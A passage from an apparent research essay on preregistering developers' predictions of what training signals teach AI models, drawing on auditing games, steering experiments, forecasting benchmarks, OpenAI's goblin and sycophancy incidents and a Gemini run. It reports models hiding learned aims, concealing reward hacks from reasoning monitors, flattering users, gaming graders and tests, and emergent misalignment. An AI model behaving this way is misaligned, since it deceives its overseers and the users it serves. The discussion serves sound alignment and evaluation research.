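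All three successful teams found the synthetic documents, which made up only one in 10,000 texts in the pre-training sample they received. The fourth team never worked out the cause and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviors. Marks and colleagues think this team had too many possible explanations to consider. In particular, without seeing the training data, it couldn't rule out that somebody had trained the model directly on each odd habit.

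The game may have been unrealistically easy for the teams with data, because real training data may contain no written explanation of a model's aims. The fastest team's success is also hard to credit to its internal tools. When the researchers later entered the prompt that had led Team 1 to the answer into an ordinary text search, one of the synthetic documents was the 20th result. And with only four teams of different sizes and backgrounds, the hours each team took are weak evidence about which technique works best.

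The researchers who trained the model confirmed its aim with a few well-chosen tests, while the team without data failed after more than 70 hours. An auditor with a registration is somewhere between the two. The registration would show what the signal was meant to reward, so chocolate in a lasagna would stand out as unexpected. It would also list rival features to test, and if one of these was "whatever the model believes reward models like", the auditor could start with the held-out errors. But the researchers in the game knew the model's true aim, whereas the developers of a real model don't and may not have listed the right rival. The auditor would therefore still need time for open-ended exploration and, if possible, the training data. No team in the game received a registration, so how much time it would save is unknown.

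Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, reproduced the model with Llama 3.3 70B. They replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Their model also exploited the held-out errors. A version trained only on demonstrations generalized less well, so what the model learned depended on the training method as well as the training content.

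Sheshadri and colleagues' model was also better at concealing what it had learned. Marks and colleagues got their model to reveal information about the errors in 11.4% of attempts by having it complete a sentence about why "the assistant" behaved strangely. This method almost never worked on the new model after it was trained in concealment. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run another game, so their replication supports the claim that a model can learn and hide such an aim, but not the finding about which teams succeed.

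Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues later built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as secret political loyalties, and had an AI agent investigate them (*AuditBench*, 2026). Models that learned their behavior from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations. The model in the original game learned from both, but the documents explicitly described the errors it exploited. Success in that game may therefore overstate how well the same methods would work on a lesson learned from rewards or examples alone.

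### Changing the activity inside the model

Behavioral tests change a model's inputs or beliefs, but researchers can also change the activity inside the network. They look for a component or pattern that is active when the model uses a suspected feature, then strengthen or weaken it as the model runs and check whether the behavior changes. This intervention, called steering, is essential because a component can be active during a behavior without contributing to it.

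In their replication of the auditing game, Sheshadri and colleagues found a component that became active both when the model exploited several different errors and when it read the synthetic documents. This suggests that one mechanism connects the errors, but they did not alter the component to test this. Its meaning was also not obvious, because in the original Llama model it had responded mainly to technical and scientific text.

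Marks and colleagues altered components and measured how much each change affected the probability of an odd output, such as chocolate in a lasagna recipe. The components with the largest effects included ones related to errors in reward models. But the direction of the effect often made no sense. Strengthening a component that represented such errors could make the model less likely to exploit one, and the researchers couldn't explain why. A registration that predicted the direction of the change could therefore fail because of a quirk in the tool, even if its account of what the model learned was right.

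Højmark and colleagues summarize a more recent result on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The model's internal activity differed between training tasks that were easier and harder to exploit, and this difference grew during training. The model also increasingly reasoned about graders without putting that reasoning into words. Steering against its internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that this steering affected how the model communicates in coding tasks, and that the model was less aware of graders in settings like ordinary use.

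The result shows, without relying on the model's own account of its reasons, that the representation of the grader influenced what the model did. It doesn't show that the model would put the grader's wishes above the user's. A person who knows an examiner will read their answer may write more clearly without becoming dishonest, and a model's communication could change in the same way. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence of grader awareness, not as a measurement of reward-seeking. Steering can also lower a model's reward by disrupting its work in general, so the experiment needs a comparison with an equally large but unrelated change.

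The company could look for a representation of the grader in the citation model and predict that weakening it will change the number of citations by less than 10%. As a comparison, the company would weaken several unrelated components by the same amount. If citations fell sharply only when it weakened the representation of the grader, the result would agree with the 25-point gap from the contrastive test. Together, the two results would be stronger evidence than either alone because the methods have different weaknesses.

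### Models that recognize a test

A reward-seeking model can pass any test it believes will be graded, as long as it can work out which answer the grader will reward. For example, a model that had learned to be honest about missing evidence would respond to the company's questions about gaps in the documents by admitting that there is no answer, but so would a model that expects the grader to reward that admission.

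If the company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is a reward-seeker, and a reward-seeker and another model would each pass such a test 95% of the time, the chance is still 20% after a pass. A contrastive test can be more informative. If a reward-seeker would show a small gap only 20% of the time and another model would show one 95% of the time, a small gap lowers the chance from 20% to 5%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate Mayo's point about severe testing.

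| Test | Could a reward-seeker pass by giving the answer it thinks the grader wants? |
|---|---|
| Questions where the intended answer is easy to guess | Yes |
| A hint about the grader in the prompt | Yes, if it sees the hint as a trap |
| Opposite planted beliefs | Only if it realizes that the beliefs are false or that the conflict is a test |
| Altering the model's internal activity | Not just by choosing its answers, but the method has its own errors |
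| Records of ordinary use | Only if it thinks a grader might be scoring ordinary use |
| Signal tests | No, because they test the grader and not the model |

Among the behavioral tests, planted beliefs offer the best protection, but that protection may not last. Højmark and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning and found no clear case of a model doubting its planted beliefs. They warn that more capable models might notice that their beliefs had been changed and suppress any behavior that would reveal their real preferences. Signal tests avoid this problem, but they cover only the first link.

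A failed test is still useful because it shows that the model misbehaved, whatever its reasons, as when a model bluffs on 21% of open questions. But a model's beliefs about a test can also cause bad behavior that might not occur elsewhere. After several cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic recreated the situations in simulations. The models took harmful actions there only after stating that the environment was not real, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

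Even a large grader gap does not show whether the model wants reward for its own sake or is a schemer that collects it as a means to another goal. Commenters on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disagreed about which was more likely in o3. One argued that a model with a long-term plan would not reveal itself by following an obvious hint. The reply was that the model's reasoning was too convoluted to tell, and that it risked little because developers were unlikely to respond to a small trick with expensive retraining.

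The model's motive affects what developers should do about a failure. Højmark and colleagues point out that training the model on the cases it failed may change only its beliefs about what graders reward. If the fictional company trained its model to stop adding citations when the prompt mentions the grader, the model could learn to distrust such remarks and still try to please the grader. It would then pass the prompt test, so the company would have to repeat the contrastive test to find out whether anything else had changed.

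## Whether developers can foresee what a signal will teach

Developers who write a registration assume they can say something definite about a model before it exists. They can often predict how well it will perform, but predicting what it will learn is much harder, and a good performance forecast doesn't help. In CoinRun, an agent that goes for the coin and one that just runs to the right would get the same training score, so even a perfect forecast of that score would not have shown which agent training would produce.

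### Forecasts of how well a model will do

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early example. OpenAI trained a series of small models in the same way as GPT-4, then fitted a curve to their final losses:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

C is the amount of computation used in training, and c is the loss that would remain however long training went on. The constant b is negative, so the loss falls as C grows. Each of the small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI extended the curve to predict its final loss, without using any partial results, and the prediction was highly accurate.

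OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. It registered these predictions before training ended, using only information available before training began. In smaller models, the average of −log(pass rate) followed a power law, falling by the same factor with each tenfold increase in computation. If this average is 1.0 for one model and 0.5 for a model with ten times the computation, it should be 0.125 for a model with a thousand times the computation. The typical pass rate would then rise from e⁻¹, or 37%, to e^(−0.125), or 88%.

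OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The method also requires small models that solve a problem at least occasionally, because a pass rate of zero gives no curve to extend. OpenAI planned to register forecasts of more capabilities before future large runs and hoped that other developers would do the same. It disclosed the GPT-4 forecasts only along with the results, so readers could not verify when the forecasts were made. Marin avoided this problem by publicly forecasting its training loss in advance.

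Researchers can also forecast the effect of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller data set. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) carried out more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained a predictor on the outcomes. The predictor estimates the model's final accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It uses 14 measurements of the data, such as its size and how repetitive it is, and 10 from a trial run of 100 training steps, such as how quickly the loss falls.

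On 370 runs held back for testing, the predictions had a root-mean-square error of 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% were within 3 points of the true score. That is accurate enough for developers to cancel many unpromising runs. In one example with four good candidates and six bad ones, screening reduced computing time from about 30 GPU-hours to 18.7.

The predictor also shows which measurements most influenced each forecast, so a developer might learn that repetitive text led to a low forecast. This explains the predicted score but doesn't show what the model will learn. Two data sets could each raise a model's accuracy by three points, one by teaching it facts and the other by teaching it that the longest answer option is usually right. The predictor could forecast both gains correctly without revealing this difference.

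### A lesson that surprised researchers

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The resulting model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice and saying that AI should enslave humans. This spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehavior is called emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the training prompts explained that the user needed insecure code for a class.

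Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. Developers writing a registration would have had a harder task, because nobody would have given them a list that included the right answer. They might well have correctly predicted that the model would write insecure code but missed the more important lesson.

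The team got misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions it had selected, but about 6% of the time on a larger set of questions fixed in advance. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), which reuses the original tests, lists 48 of these preregistered questions, on topics such as creative writing, medical advice and vulnerable users. Fixing the questions in advance gave a better idea of how widespread the effect was, but did not help the team discover it.

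Once researchers knew about emergent misalignment, they could predict it for similar data, such as bad medical or financial advice. It is harder to predict from data that looks harmless. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports fine-tuning models on two sets of unusual preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. Of the coherent answers to the eight original questions, 5.88% were misaligned after training on the aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on the scatological ones. The paper compares these rates with the 4.01% that other researchers found after training on deliberately misaligned code. The rates come from different experiments, so their ranking means little, but a lack of malicious content in the data is evidently a weak reason to predict that a model will stay well behaved.

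A registration should also name the misbehavior it expects. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in which behaviors changed, and a low overall rate can hide a large change in one of them. A prediction that "misalignment will stay below 5%" could therefore prove correct even if the model had become much more deceptive. The paper proposes measuring eight behaviors separately and comparing the results with those for the original model and for models trained on matched harmless data. It also measures capability separately, because a model that has become less capable can give bad answers that look like misalignment.

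### Forecasting the lesson from the data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether anyone can predict such effects before training. Its more than 5,000 questions combine 17 models, 32 data sets and 16 kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and flattery. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular data set will significantly increase one kind of misbehavior, by more than training on harmless data would. To find the answers, the researchers trained the models and then gave them 200 multiple-choice items for each misbehavior, each with one misaligned option.

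The forecasters had to make predictions about the five most capable models and about data sets they had not seen. The table gives the chance that a forecaster assigned a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the misbehavior increased than to one where it did not.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 |
| Best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.6, with only a prompt | 0.653 |
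| Open model trained on the forecasting task | 0.682 |
| System that combines four signals | 0.801 |

Most leading models did little better than guessing, and models asked to forecast the effects of their own training did worse than guessing. So a developer can't just ask a capable model what a data set will teach it.

The best system had a language model inspect the data and score how consistently the data pushed toward each misbehavior. To make a prediction about one misbehavior, a simple statistical model then combined four numbers: its score, the highest score for any misbehavior, how often it had increased in earlier runs, and how often the AI model showed it before training. Of the two scores, the statistical model relied almost entirely on the highest one. The system therefore seems to work mainly by recognizing data that will make a model misbehave in general, and it depends largely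 on past frequencies to predict which misbehaviors will result.

The system's predictions are useful but not very precise. It was right 69.7% of the time on a test set where half the cases showed an increase, but only about 22% of cases in the original test set showed one. At that rate, a system that catches 70% of the real increases and raises a false alarm in 30% of the other cases would correctly flag 154 of every 1,000 cases and wrongly flag 234, so only about 40% of its warnings would be right. A developer could still use the warnings to decide which data sets to examine more closely.

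Every question in the test also names the misbehavior, so the system never has to identify one unprompted. Many of the data sets were designed to cause a particular failure, and all the training used demonstrations rather than rewards. Chen and colleagues used the system's signals to remove suspicious examples from real training data. Models trained on the filtered data usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

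Researchers have also tried to train models to predict their own generalization. They chose 100 areas of advice, such as careers and finance, and used half of them for this training. For example, they would fine-tune a copy of a model on bad career advice and record how it answered questions about money. They would then put a few of the career examples in the original model's prompt and train it to give the fine-tuned copy's answers about money. They hoped that training on 2,500 pairs of areas would teach the model how fine-tuning generalizes.

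A model with 4 billion parameters learned to predict fairly well how misaligned the fine-tuned copies would be. In areas it had not seen, its predictions were more accurate than those of the same model without the special training, and they also beat baselines that shuffled real answers between areas. A model with 0.5 billion parameters did worse than the shuffled baselines, largely because the misalignment scores it predicted were not distributed like the real ones. This result isn't very informative, though, because the area in which the small model was fine-tuned seemed to make almost no difference to its answers.

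The researchers recognized that a person could easily guess that bad advice in one area leads to bad advice in another. They also tried questions about everyday preferences, and a 14-billion-parameter model did well on these too, but people could have guessed many of those connections. For example, a model trained to say it dreamed of being an artist also said it handled stress through creative activities. To test surprising generalization, the researchers first had to reproduce it by ordinary fine-tuning, which they could not do with models of up to 14 billion parameters. Nobody yet knows, therefore, whether the method would work on surprising cases, where developers most need it.

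Another approach predicts the effect of data from the model's internal activity. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, used data sets that secretly encourage a preference, for instance for pandas, although both people and language models had removed everything that seemed related to it. The researchers ran an untrained copy of the model on the data and averaged its internal activity. They added a multiple of this average to the model's activity while it answered questions such as what its favorite animal was. They then compared the predicted preference with the actual one after training. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, an open model:

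| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions were close. The third got the direction right but greatly underestimated the effect, and the fourth got the direction wrong. Searching the data for keywords, or asking GPT-4o to judge it, revealed nothing, so even a rough warning was an improvement. But Wang and colleagues tried multiples between 0 and 8 and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to what happened after training, these figures are not forecasts, because a developer wouldn't know before training which multiple to choose. A registration would have to fix the multiple in advance.

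All these methods concern demonstrations. Forecasting what a reward will teach is harder, because the model will learn from answers it has not yet written. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) introduces a formal way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. According to the paper, discussion of this question currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments. Developers could use such measurements to learn why a trait is spreading and to improve their next prediction.

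### How the goblins spread

The history of OpenAI's goblins shows what developers might have been able to predict about a real reward. The reward was meant to teach ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The instructions for that personality described a playful and wise mentor who undercuts pretension "through playful use of language".

OpenAI first noticed a problem in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

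The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions could explain some of this, but not why the habit kept growing from one model to the next.

OpenAI then compared training answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that the Nerdy reward favored answers with those words in 76.2% of the data sets. These were existing answers that could also differ in other ways, so the reward may partly have favored playful answers that happened to mention creatures, but in either case training made creature words more common.

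The habit also grew by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions, where the reward did not apply, but the absolute increases could still be very different. For example, if the habit doubled in both settings, it could go from 10% to 20% of answers with the instructions and from 0.1% to 0.2% without them.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could have spread the habit further. The reward favored playful answers, some of which mentioned creatures, so the model mentioned creatures more often. OpenAI used some of the model's answers as demonstrations in later training, which made the habit stronger. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the demonstrations for GPT-5.5, along with unusual numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

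OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5, which was already in training, never offered the Nerdy personality but still mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

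Filtering may not be enough to stop such a habit from passing to the next model. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that Google's Gemini models acquire from demonstrations written by another model, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail people in a contrived test. Replacing the answers to some small sets of prompts with a different model's answers removed both traits, but deleting the same prompts and their answers did not. The researchers still don't know which features of the data carry the traits.

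### What OpenAI could have registered

It would be unfair to expect a registration to have named goblins. Nothing in the personality's instructions mentions them, and a list of every odd word a playful model might overuse would be endless. A fair reconstruction can use only what OpenAI could have known when it designed the reward, namely what style it wanted and where it would apply the reward. A causal story based on that might have read:

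> The reward favors playful, accurate answers. It does not favor any particular word or image. The model will learn to write playfully when the Nerdy instructions are present. Its style in other settings will not change, because it receives this reward only with those instructions.

OpenAI's evidence most directly contradicts the last claim, about the scope of the lesson. A team could reasonably have believed that claim, because in the experiments on inoculation prompting, an instruction in the training prompts often prevented a trait from appearing where the instruction was absent. A team might have expected the Nerdy instructions to work the same way. They did not, possibly because they called for playfulness and never mentioned creatures. In the experiments, a similar instruction that did not mention the trait had little effect.

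The claim would also have needed the right test. If OpenAI had asked people to rate the playfulness of ordinary answers before and after training, an occasional mention of goblins would hardly have changed the average, and the prediction could have passed. A better test would compare how often the model uses each word, with and without the instructions. The prediction would be that no word more than doubles in frequency outside the Nerdy setting, which developers could check without anticipating goblins in particular.

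Such a broad search needs a lot of data. If OpenAI checked 20,000 words at the usual 5% level, about 1,000 would appear to change by chance. Dividing the 5% by 20,000 solves this but makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose a word appears in one answer in 10,000 and becomes 175% more common. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, OpenAI would need nearly 400,000 answers from each model. It could reduce this number by using one sample to find suspicious words and a second to test only those. Ordinary changes between models would also make some words twice as common, so OpenAI would need to look more closely at each failure.

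Hindsight can make this reconstruction look better than it should. Someone who knows about the goblins will think of counting words, but a team in 2025 might have checked length, accuracy and the number of jokes instead. A fairer experiment would give the original instructions and reward to people who don't know what happened and ask them to write a registration. Researchers could then count how many predicted that the style would stay in its setting, and how many chose a test that would have detected the spread. They should also include personality rewards that caused no trouble, because OpenAI would have learned little about this reward from a test that every reward fails.

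A successful test would have shown OpenAI that the lesson had spread beyond its setting and which words were involved. The company would still have had to trace those words to a reward, but it could have started with the reward whose registration had just failed, before training the next model on text that contained the habit.

### Flattery and hidden shortcuts

OpenAI had a better chance of foreseeing a problem with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The update was meant to make the model's personality "feel more intuitive and effective", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Instead, the model became sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

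OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes involving the model's memory of users and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings may therefore not have been the only cause of the sycophancy.

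An example with invented numbers shows how rewards interact. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.7 and the ratings have a weight of 0.3, the candid answer scores higher overall by 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.02. A fairly small change in the weights reverses which answer training favors, even though neither reward has changed.

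OpenAI could therefore have registered the claim that, under the combined signal, agreeing with a user who is wrong doesn't raise the total reward. It could have tested this before training by scoring pairs of candid and flattering answers. The company had reason to consider this, because its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and its Model Spec already discouraged the behavior. But none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update after its standard tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it, although some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

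*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

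| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up by 26% |
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Down by 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone monitoring only the model's words would have thought it was cheating much less. In a similar run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, the model kept discussing hacking about as often as before. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty on reasoning caused the model to discuss hacking less.

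The figures also show why a registration should specify its measure exactly. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260, the number the model mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801, a drop of only 10%. The 61% fall in words about hacking must therefore measure something different, perhaps how much the model wrote about each hack. A prediction that "the model will remain open about its shortcuts" could seem nearly true by one measure and clearly false by the other.

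The registered claim here would have been that the penalty depends on the solution and not on the reasoning. Google could have tested it before training with pairs of responses that had identical solutions but different reasoning, one describing a shortcut and the other leaving it out. Any difference in the penalty would have exposed the mistake. Google could also have predicted that the share of unmentioned hacks would not rise, giving it a second chance to notice the problem during the run.

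Both companies could have run these signal tests without knowing how the model would generalize. Foreseeing the goblins would have required predicting generalization, which the forecasting methods do least well. But all three cases became public because something went wrong, so they can't show how often developers' expectations are right. To find that out, developers would have to record their predictions for ordinary training runs too, including those that go as planned.

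## Whether developers should register their causal stories

The argument for registration has five premises:

1. Training often leaves open which of several lessons a model will learn, as when the CoinRun agent ran past the coin.
2. Developers have an intention specific enough to turn out wrong, as OpenAI did when it rewarded a playful style in only one personality.
3. Writing the intention down first limits how far developers can reinterpret it later, because readers can compare a dated plan with the report.
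4. Tests can expose a mismatch between the intention and the lesson, as the promise-keeping task did with o3.
5. The benefit of registering is greater than the cost.

If all five premises are true, developers should register their causal stories, but most of the premises support testing rather than registration. Developers could decide what they want a signal to teach, build cases where the intended and rival features differ, and test the finished model on them without writing anything down first. Only the premise about reinterpretation gives a reason to write the story down beforehand, so the argument for registration depends on how much doing so adds to tests that developers could run anyway.

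Suppose registering a training signal takes five working days, and a fault found after release takes 200 days to trace and repair. Registration then makes up for the time it takes if it prevents one such fault for every 40 signals. However, a fault counts only if developers would have missed it, or explained it away, after running the same tests without a registration. Nobody has measured how often that happens. Much of the five days would go into designing tests, which careful developers would do anyway, so for them registration would add less than five days of work.

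*Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, reports that pre-registration can make projects longer and more stressful, although researchers recommend it overall. Vaccaro adds that people who follow a plan strictly sometimes have to report an analysis they have come to think is poor.

### Two laboratories

Two fictional laboratories, Alder and Birch, train identical models with the same data and grader. Each reports the same nine tests, and both models pass them all. Alder wrote its causal story and chose its tests before training, while Birch wrote its story afterwards. The models are equally safe, because recording the story in advance doesn't change what Alder's model does.

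Some philosophers would say the evidence is equally good too. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), an encyclopedia entry on the debate, quotes John Maynard Keynes's view that the special virtue of prediction is "altogether imaginary". Keynes thought that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have other reasons for it, and that the extra support comes from those reasons. John Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, also denies that the order of theory and evidence matters in itself. Choi describes a related puzzle from the philosopher Alan Musgrave. If two scientists arrive at the same theory and only one of them used a certain result to build it, it seems odd that the result supports the theory for one scientist and not for the other.

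Regulators and customers see only what the laboratories report, so they can use Alder's record to learn how it chose its tests. Somebody who had watched everything both laboratories did would probably learn little from it. Suppose a model that had learned the wrong lesson would pass any one test half the time, independently of the others. It would pass nine tests fixed in advance about 0.2% of the time. If Birch ran 18 tests and reported only nine that its model passed, the same faulty model would have enough passes for a perfect report about 59% of the time. If Birch ran only nine tests, its evidence is as good as Alder's, but it has no way to show this.

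The date of registration matters less for a simple measurement. Deborah Mayo gives the example of calculating a class's average exam score. The average is bound to fit the scores because it is calculated from them, but it is still almost certainly right. Similarly, if Birch counts how often its model bluffs on 500 questions, the result is good evidence whether or not anyone predicted it. But Birch's explanation of why the model bluffs needs an independent test.

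Alder's record is also evidence of how well Alder predicts its model's behaviour. This matters because nine tests cover far fewer situations than the model will meet in use, and a laboratory that understands its model should be able to predict how it will behave in new ones. To measure this ability directly, Chan proposes in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* that a regulator write new tests, describe them to the developer, and ask for a yes-or-no prediction on each before anyone runs them. If the developer did little better than chance, the regulator could demand more testing or block the release.

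Chan also points out that a developer who is unsure about its model could run more tests without predicting anything. And if all developers predict about equally badly, their scores won't help a regulator decide whom to trust. A fair score would have to include a laboratory's failures. Choi cites an estimate that researchers never published close to half of the studies registered on a large public repository, so counting only the published successes would make their predictions look too good.

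Now suppose that both models bluff on 21% of the open questions, and Alder had predicted at most 15%. Alder has to report a failed prediction. Birch can truthfully report that its model bluffs less than the starting model did, without mentioning that it had hoped for better. The record makes Alder's model safer only if Alder or somebody else acts on the failure.

### What a dated record showed at OpenAI

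OpenAI has publicly registered forecasts of a model's misbehavior, though not a causal story. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. They used the rate of each kind of misbehavior in these replies as their forecast.

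They registered two comparisons. One was with the assumption that each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as it was in the previous model. The other was with forecasts from OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. The p-values below give the chance of a result at least as favorable to the new method if it were no better.

| Version of the analysis | Against no change | Against the standard tests |
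|---|---|---|
| March 6, before GPT-5.4's release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after improving the simulation but before seeing the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After seeing the outcomes and correcting two errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Both corrections made the new method look worse. One fixed a rate that had been copied as 74 incidents per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Someone who saw only the last row might take 0.047 as a successful test of a prediction. Williams and colleagues say the result should not be called confirmatory, because they made the final corrections after seeing the outcomes. Readers can use the earlier versions to check this and to see how much the result depended on the analysis.

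A laboratory's forecasting record can look good just because little has changed, so a registration should include a simple baseline to compare its predictions with. Across three models, the forecasts and the actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but for GPT-5.4 the method did not beat the assumption of no change overall.

### Tests as targets

A company that has promised to report certain tests has a reason to make its model pass them, which it can do without fixing the underlying fault. How much this damages the evidence depends on how the company uses the tests. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which 10% of a laboratory's training ideas would produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change is enough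 to make a misaligned model pass without making it aligned.

If the laboratory penalizes the model during training for failing the test, the model will probably learn to fool it, and the chance that the model is aligned stays at about 10%. The laboratory could instead save the test for the end, discard any model that fails and try another idea at random. Of all attempts, 9% would then produce an aligned model that passes and 9% a misaligned model that passes, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Retraining until a model passes is therefore much better than training on the test.

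A commenter on the post objects that the ideas may not succeed or fail independently. If alignment is hard, perhaps none of them works. As an extreme example, suppose there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none does. The table gives the chance that the first model to pass is aligned.

| Attempt that first passes | Ideas succeed independently | Ideas all succeed or all fail |
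|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 50% | 10% |
| Third | 50% | 1% |

Real ideas are probably somewhere in between, so outsiders need to know how many attempts came before the one that passed. Registration can supply this number if the company has to file every attempt. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a content-generating system, used rules of this kind. The researchers limited how many times they could change the system and kept every failed attempt. After seeing the formal test data, they could not use it to tune a later version and then present the same data as independent evidence.

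A registration should also say which tests the company may train on. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the earlier post, argues that some measures are more useful for training and others are more useful when held back for testing. The fictional company with the citation grader might train its model not to add redundant citations, but save the test with planted beliefs for the end.

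Companies could also try many tests in private and register only those they expect to pass. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a stronger safeguard than asking people to disclose this. The researchers developed their method on 14 existing models, registered it on March 25, 2026, and then applied it to models released later. They could not have tuned it to models that didn't exist yet. Model tests registered before training have much the same protection. Signal tests don't, because the grader already exists, but an outsider could write their counterfactual pairs after the company registers its predictions.

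Developers could still game registration slowly, by repairing whatever their tests catch and carrying the remaining faults into the next model. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that fixing exploitable training environments one by one is likely to leave the hacks that are harder to catch. If the registered tests stay the same, later models could pass more of them while the remaining faults become harder to see.

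### Vague stories and large training runs

Developers can avoid being proved wrong by predicting very little, and numerical limits make this harder. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) registered 11 forecasts about future models, each with a result that would prove it wrong. One was that Claude Opus 4.8 would score between 9 and 10 on a measure called safety calibration, so any score below 9 would count as a failure. But a precise forecast can still be easy to meet. This one predicted that the score would remain stable, which might happen under many different accounts of what the model had learned.

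Before training, a company could give its registration and several invented sets of results to someone outside the team. If that person can't say which results would refute the causal story, the story is too vague. The invented results should include some that the story's main rival explanation would predict, since a test that both explanations pass can't distinguish them.

Sometimes developers have no specific story to register. OpenAI added users' ratings to GPT-4o's reward and explains that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is a sensible reason to use the ratings, but it doesn't identify a feature of good answers. An article in the online magazine of AAAI, an association of AI researchers, points out that registering a study makes sense only if there is a hypothesis to test. Developers without a hypothesis could mark the signal as exploratory and watch it more closely,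 since admitting ignorance is more useful than making up a story to fill in the form.

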